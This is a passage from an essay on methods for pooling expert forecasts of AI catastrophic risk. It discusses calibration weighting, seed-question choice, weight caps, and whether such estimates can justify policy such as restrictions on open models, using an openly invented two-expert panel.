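David Keith and Granger Morgan argue that experts' judgments sometimes should not be combined at all. In a 1996 editorial, *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?*, Keith argued that averaging makes sense when experts share a model of the world and disagree about quantities within it. But when they hold different models, he argued, the share of experts who believe a view is not the probability that it is true. Morgan made a similar argument in *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014). Both prefer to run the policy analysis separately under each model and see whether the decision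 changes.

AI experts do seem to hold different models of how AI will develop. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes its biggest disagreement with two critics as "paradigmatic". The project expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, after which arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. The critics expect much slower change.

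Suppose a law would restrict the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. One school of experts puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and thinks the law would reduce it to 18. The other puts the risk at 0.12 percent and thinks the law would raise it to 0.15, because fewer outsiders could find and fix the models' faults. With equal weights, the average risk falls from 10.1 to 9.1 percent, so the law looks helpful and the average hides the second school's belief that it would backfire. Listing each school's estimates in a separate row would show this disagreement.

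An analyst can still coherently give each model a probability and average over them, and an official who has to vote on the law will do something like this, even if only privately. Keeping the schools separate stops an analyst from averaging them unnoticed, but it also means somebody must decide whether a theory with a single prominent defender counts as a school.

### Rejecting the probabilities

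Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, don't want governments to rely on forecasts of AI extinction, though they don't object to researchers or companies making them. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, as car insurers do, or to a trustworthy model, as astronomers do for asteroids. Neither exists for AI extinction, so the forecaster can only appeal to a good record on other questions, which is what calibration weighting offers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe it, because skill at predicting elections gives no reason to expect skill at predicting aliens.

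They add that scoring can barely detect people who exaggerate small risks. For example, one forecaster might always report the true probability of an event, while another does the same but rounds anything below 1 percent up to 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts before the first forecaster was 95 percent likely to be ahead on a standard scoring rule.

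That figure depends on the even spread, which makes very unlikely events scarce. A test of only rare events would work much faster. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events that really have a chance of one in 10,000. Most likely none of them will happen, an outcome that has only a 5 percent chance under that person's forecasts. A few hundred questions could therefore expose a general habit of inflating small risks. They would not expose a habit of inflating only the risk from AI, so the point about aliens still holds.

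Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must be able to explain its use of power, and should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This matters most when the burden is uneven, as it would be if restrictions on open models fell on the companies and users who benefit from them. A calibration score can show that a forecaster is good at forecasting, but a developer can accept that and still reasonably reject the forecast, so the score doesn't provide the explanation the government owes.

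But a government that leaves AI alone also relies on a belief about the risk, and the people exposed to that risk could reasonably reject that belief too. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, wrote that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do some good across a wide range of risk estimates, which is sensible where such policies exist. But when a measure is justified only if the risk is high, officials need some view of how high it is, and they act on an implicit probability even if they decline to state one.

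### Knowing better and having authority

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund gives a more general reason for doubting that expertise justifies power. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people must obey someone because that person knows better. A doctor may know what a patient ought to eat, but this gives the doctor no right to control the patient's diet. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

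Calibration weighting identifies experts by an open test instead of by reputation, which may solve this problem where everyone accepts the test. But on AI risk, people who disagree about who knows best would also disagree about which seed questions to use in the test.

Estlund also warns that a group selected for its knowledge may have other features that do more harm than its knowledge does good. The people who score best on questions about AI benchmarks and revenue might be unusually likely to work for AI companies or own shares in them. But his defence of democracy rests partly on the claim that it tends to make better decisions than chance would, so evidence about who forecasts well can still have a place within a democratic procedure.

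Cooke's side can answer that a panel gives advice and has no authority over anyone. Research Outreach quotes him as wanting to "quantify uncertainty, not to remove it from the decision process", and Colson and Cooke write that expert judgement should not have the final word on any issue. If a legislature hears the weighted estimate and its critics and then votes, the legislature still makes the decision.

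This is a good answer as long as officials can ignore the advice. If a statute suspended a company's licence whenever the panel's estimate passed 1 percent, the panel and whoever wrote its seed questions would be exercising power. In many cases between these two, the advice is officially optional but hard to resist, as when officials on Montserrat cited the scientists' numbers for unpopular evacuations. The more an estimate binds people, the more say they or their representatives should have over the test. A forecasting website need only disclose its seed questions, but the legislature should approve those of a panel whose estimate triggers a legal penalty. The legislature would find this very difficult, which is a reason not to write such statutes.

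### Remedies

The most promising reform is for opposing camps to agree on the seed questions before anyone knows the answers. Careful analysts already do something similar. In the 2018 ice-sheet study, according to Cooke and colleagues, agreeing on the best seed questions took longer than producing them. On an AI panel, each camp could propose questions and veto the other's. The camp that scored worse could then no longer complain that its rivals had chosen the questions, and a camp that couldn't propose any near-term questions would have to admit it.

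The result could still be fragile. With the obvious compromise, where each side supplies half of the questions, one more question could overturn the estimate on the invented panel. The camps might also agree on questions that are fair but barely relevant. Their agreement would bind only the camps, not the developers and citizens who had no part in it.

Publishing results under several seed sets shows readers how much the choice of set matters. The invented panel would report 19.9 percent, 0.26 percent and 10.1 percent side by side. As with the separate estimates of deaths from fine particles, this is enough when every figure supports the same decision. All three figures would justify a cheap safety measure worth taking at a risk of 0.1 percent, but 0.26 percent would not justify one that needs a risk of 1 percent. The organiser should also announce the sets in advance, since otherwise it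 will be tempting to leave out one that gives an awkward result.

A cap on any one expert's weight reduces the damage that a badly chosen seed set can do. On the invented panel it would work as follows:

| Largest weight allowed | Pooled risk, benchmark and revenue seeds | Pooled risk, accident and growth seeds |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 19.9% | 0.26% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 2.1% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 5.1% |
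| 50% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

No theory determines the right level for a cap, and at 50 percent the test no longer affects this two-person panel. A cap may also reduce accuracy. Cooke and colleagues found that weighting doubled the score on held-out seeds in studies where one expert took all the weight, compared with a gain of 40 percent elsewhere. But those panels may have contained an outstanding expert, and in the simulated panels of eight, spreading the weight reduced errors more. A cap on individuals also doesn't prevent one school of thought from dominating, because five people who share a theory can hold all of a panel's weight at 20 percent each.

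Weighting experts separately at each step of a risk argument, using seed questions on that step's subject, would keep skill at one subject from giving them influence over another. Suppose the fast-change expert arrives at a 20 percent risk of catastrophe by estimating an 80 percent chance that dangerously capable systems will exist by 2100, and a 25 percent chance that they cause a catastrophe if they do. The generalist arrives at 0.12 percent, with estimates of 40 percent and 0.3 percent. Seed questions about AI progress could set the weights for the first step, while the second step keeps equal weights because there are no good seed questions for it. The pooled risk is then 10.1 percent if the fast-change expert gets all the weight on the first step, and 5.1 percent if the generalist does.

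The test therefore changes the estimated risk by only a factor of two, which is about as much influence as questions on AI progress should have. But even if it favors the fast-change expert on the first step, the risk could be anything from 0.24 to 20 percent, depending on whom one believes about the second, because most of the disagreement is about that step and nobody can test it. Splitting the argument can also combine beliefs that don't belong together, since the chance of harm may depend on how suddenly the capable systems arrive. And moderate confidence at every step can add up to overconfidence about the whole. Cooke illustrates this in Research Outreach with four throws of a die. One can be fairly sure that any given throw won't be a six, but at least one six will turn up about half the time.

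Printing the equally weighted result next to the calibration-weighted one takes almost no extra work. In the Great Lakes study, calibration weighting gave seven of the nine experts no weight, yet Colson and Cooke report that the median losses were similar under both methods and that the equally weighted ranges were on average 34 percent wider. Readers who distrusted the weights could see that the weights hardly affected the central estimates. If the two results were far apart, readers would know that the answer depends on the calibration test, but not which figure to believe. Since one extreme expert can dominate an equally weighted average too, the report should include every expert's own estimate, as Hanea and colleagues also recommend.

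Colson and Cooke suggest that the analyst might use equal weights for a study if weighting beats equal weighting on the seeds that set the weights but loses on held-out ones. An AI panel could make this a rule and hold out whole subjects. On the invented panel, both sets of weights would probably fail, leaving the equally weighted figure of 10.1 percent, which no test supports.
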